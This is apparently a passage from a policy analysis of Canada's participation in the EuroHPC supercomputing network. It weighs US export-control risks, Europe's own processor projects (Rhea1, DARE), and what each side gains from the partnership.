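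The interruption lasted less than three weeks, but it showed that a government order can cut off access to a model. EuroHPC membership would not have prevented the interruption, because customers of a closed model send their requests to the developer's computers, and the developer can stop answering them at any time.

Open-weight models are safer in this respect because users download the trained parameters and run the model themselves, so the US government cannot recall a copy already on a computer in Jülich or Toronto. Canadian researchers can use their time on European supercomputers to adapt such models or train smaller ones of their own, which gives them some independence.

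Europe's public supercomputers will not soon produce a replacement for the best American models. In the preamble to its January 2026 amendment, the Council of the European Union expects the most advanced AI factories to develop "mainly middle-range AI models". It assigns the next generation of frontier models to the gigafactories, which do not exist yet.

Europeans disagree about how much this matters. *Europe 2031*, a scenario about the continent's future, warns of economic ruin if Europe loses access to the leading American models. Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, objects mainly to the idea that Europe should accept almost any terms for that access, including energy and planning concessions to American cloud companies. The objection has merit, because a government that gives those companies more of its electricity and land for secure access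 to their models may end up more dependent on them. But the events of June 2026 make the scenario's basic warning harder to dismiss.

### How American export controls could reach a European machine

The US Commerce Department's export rules apply to American goods anywhere in the world. Under the foreign direct product rule, they can also cover chips that a foreign factory makes with American technology, software or equipment. Almost every advanced chip factory uses American equipment, so Washington can regulate the chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan for Nvidia. If it wrote the rule broadly enough, it could also regulate chips that a European company designed.

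An order against European supercomputers would affect new purchases first. EuroHPC would need a licence for each large delivery of chips, and the Commerce Department could refuse the licence, delay it or set conditions on who may use the machine. It could also restrict spare parts, technical support and software updates.

Machines already in service would decline slowly. If 3% of JUPITER's 24,000 chips failed each year (an invented rate, for illustration) and nobody could replace them, about 86% would still work after five years. Nvidia says its chips contain no kill switch, so the US government has no known way to turn them off remotely. Losing upgrades would do more damage, because competitors elsewhere would have much faster chips after five years.

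The United States has already come close to dividing EuroHPC's members. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence for exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world. It exempted 18 close allies from most of the limits. Canada was on that list with ten EU countries, including Germany, Finland, Italy, Spain and Sweden. The other 17 EU countries were not, although they include the hosts of six of EuroHPC's eleven running supercomputers:

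- Bulgaria;
- Czechia;
- Greece;
- Luxembourg;
- Portugal;
- Slovenia.

Those six machines are small enough that the limits might not have affected them much. The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal in May 2025, two days before most of it was due to apply. Even so, the rule showed that American officials were willing to treat EU countries differently from one another, which would be very hard to manage for a body that buys machines for all of them.

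Canada does not reduce its exposure to American export controls by using computers in Europe. The United States has long allowed most goods to go to Canada without a licence, so Canada has often had better treatment than much of the EU. The supply of chips may therefore be more secure for a computer in Ontario than for one in Greece.

A complete embargo on European research centres seems unlikely. American controls have focused on China, and Nvidia and AMD would lose valuable customers. A limited restriction, or the threat of one during trade negotiations, is easier to imagine. Trump has already threatened Europe's trade over associate membership, and Mollman reports that Washington put 50% tariffs on about $20 billion of Canadian imports after trade talks failed this summer.

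### Europe's own processors

Europe has been trying to design a supercomputer processor since 2018, when the EU-funded European Processor Initiative began. SiPearl, a French company that came out of the project, finished the design of its first chip, Rhea1, in 2025, several years later than planned. Rhea1 is a general-purpose processor with 80 cores, so it competes more with the chips that run ordinary programs than with Nvidia's AI chips.

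JUPITER's designers planned for its European Rhea1 processors to reach about 5 petaflops and its Nvidia chips 1,000, so the European processors would supply about half a percent of the machine's speed. They are still useful for programs that run badly on graphics chips.

Rhea1 is also only partly European. SiPearl licensed the core design from Arm, a British company with a Japanese majority owner, and TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan. TSMC is building a factory in Dresden with three European partners, but it will use older manufacturing methods than the latest AI chips require.

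A second, more ambitious project, DARE, started in March 2025 with a budget of €240 million for its first three years. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center leads its 38 partners, who are developing a general-purpose processor, an accelerator for scientific calculations and an AI chip. All three use RISC-V, an open standard for the basic instructions a processor follows. Any company can adopt it without a licence from Arm or an American firm. DARE would reduce American control over chip design, but its partners would still need an advanced factory to make the chips.

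EuroHPC has not waited for these projects. Its next exascale machine, Alice Recoque, will use AMD's graphics chips, so EuroHPC will have a second American supplier instead of a European one. The law allows this because the Council of the European Union preferred a European supply chain but also asked for "the best components, technologies and knowledge". For AI, those two aims conflict, and EuroHPC has sensibly chosen the machines that researchers can use now.

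Canadian researchers could join such processor projects where the calls are open to them. This might do more to reduce Canada's dependence on American technology than computing time on JUPITER, but probably not before the 2030s.

### Whether Canada exchanges one dependence for another

All of EuroHPC's machines are in the EU, which holds half the votes on the Governing Board and can close some calls to non-EU countries. A sceptic could reasonably say that Canada has replaced its dependence on the United States with dependence on the EU.

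Farrell (2026), a political scientist, argues in *Canada is cosying up to Europe* that a new partner might not be enough, because Canada's problem goes well beyond trade. Its military and parts of its policymaking are deeply tied to the United States. Vass Bednar, who runs the Canadian Shield Institute, a think tank on economic sovereignty, made a related criticism. "A coalition of the willing is great," she told Osman and Hemmadi. "But what else is Canada going to do?" She said Canada has hesitated to confront the large technology companies for fear of American retaliation.

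The objection is right about who controls the machines, but Canada's position is very different from that of an American cloud customer. The customer has a contract, while Canada has a seat, a vote on the conditions of access and a set of published rules, and the EU would need the support of other states to expel it. Membership also gives Canadian researchers another option without stopping them from using American computers.

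Two suppliers are safer than one if the same event does not cut off both. Suppose, for illustration, that over some period Canadian researchers have a one in ten chance of losing their American computing and a one in ten chance of losing EuroHPC's. If the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing both is only one in a hundred. The true risk is higher because European machines use American chips. But those chips would keep running for years after an embargo, long enough for Canada to find alternatives.

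Canada could make the relationship more equal by offering European teams time on its planned public supercomputer, since the EU would then have something to lose by shutting Canadians out. Solomon has said that the machine is for Canadian research and development first (Osman, 2025, *Canada’s supercomputer is for Canadian research and development first, says AI Minister*). He said this as Canada was about to announce a computing agreement with Britain's national supercomputing centre in Edinburgh, so giving Canadians priority evidently does not rule out sharing the machine with others.

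The domestic machine is the best answer to the objection because Canada will control who uses it, but it too will almost certainly contain American chips. With both machines, Canada would be much less exposed to decisions by American cloud companies, but about as exposed as before to decisions by the US Commerce Department.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) similarly concludes that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that together they can keep some freedom of action. That seems right for Canada and the EU if they coordinate what they buy. A joint order for chips, or a promise to buy DARE's processors when they are ready, would give them more bargaining power than shared access to existing machines does.

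### What the EU gains, and its doubts about outsiders

Canada's most obvious contribution is people. The Council on Foreign Relations credits researchers in Toronto and Montreal with some of the central advances behind today's AI, including the 2012 image-recognition program AlexNet. It also notes that American companies did most of the commercial development, often by buying Canadian firms or hiring their researchers. Similarly, AMD's graphics chip business began as ATI, an Ontario company that AMD bought in 2006.

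Europe could gain from Canadian research that might otherwise go to the United States, but only if it offers competitive jobs and investment. EuroHPC projects can bring Canadian engineers into European consortia. According to TechSpot, von der Leyen expects the EU to benefit from Canada's technology companies, of which Cohere is the best known in AI.

A smelter in British Columbia produces germanium, which manufacturers use in optical fibre and some chips. China dominates the world supply and has restricted its exports since 2023. A Canadian source would reduce Europe's dependence on China more than its dependence on the United States.

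The partnership could reduce the EU's dependence on the United States for energy. The United States supplied more than half of the EU's liquefied natural gas in 2025, and Mollman reports that Canada and the EU will study the feasibility of sending Canadian gas to Europe. One obstacle is that Canada's only large export terminal is on the Pacific coast. Thimm and von Ondarza's *Kanadas Angebot an Europa* presents Canada as more than a trading partner for Europe, and on this evidence its value to the EU is broader than its small contribution to computing.

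The EU has been wary of admitting outsiders to strategic programmes. In 2021 the European Commission tried to keep the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Israel out of sensitive quantum and space projects under Horizon Europe. It has been more open to Canada, the only country outside Europe in SAFE, the EU's €150 billion defence procurement scheme, according to Osman and Hemmadi. Britain's talks to join the scheme collapsed over money in November 2025.

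Countries waiting to join the EU may also resent a special status for Canada, according to Chatham House's *‘Coupling without fusion’* (2026). Albania, Moldova and four other candidates have little reason to resent Canada's position in EuroHPC, because they already have the same vote. Ukraine, another candidate, is not a EuroHPC member.

Canada's closeness to the United States is probably the hardest problem for EU officials. A Canadian company that joins a European quantum project may later sell itself to an American company or move to the United States. D-Wave, a quantum computing company from British Columbia, now has its headquarters there, although many of its engineers are still in Canada. Ownership rules can protect European technology, but they can also exclude the Canadian companies that most need foreign investors to grow.
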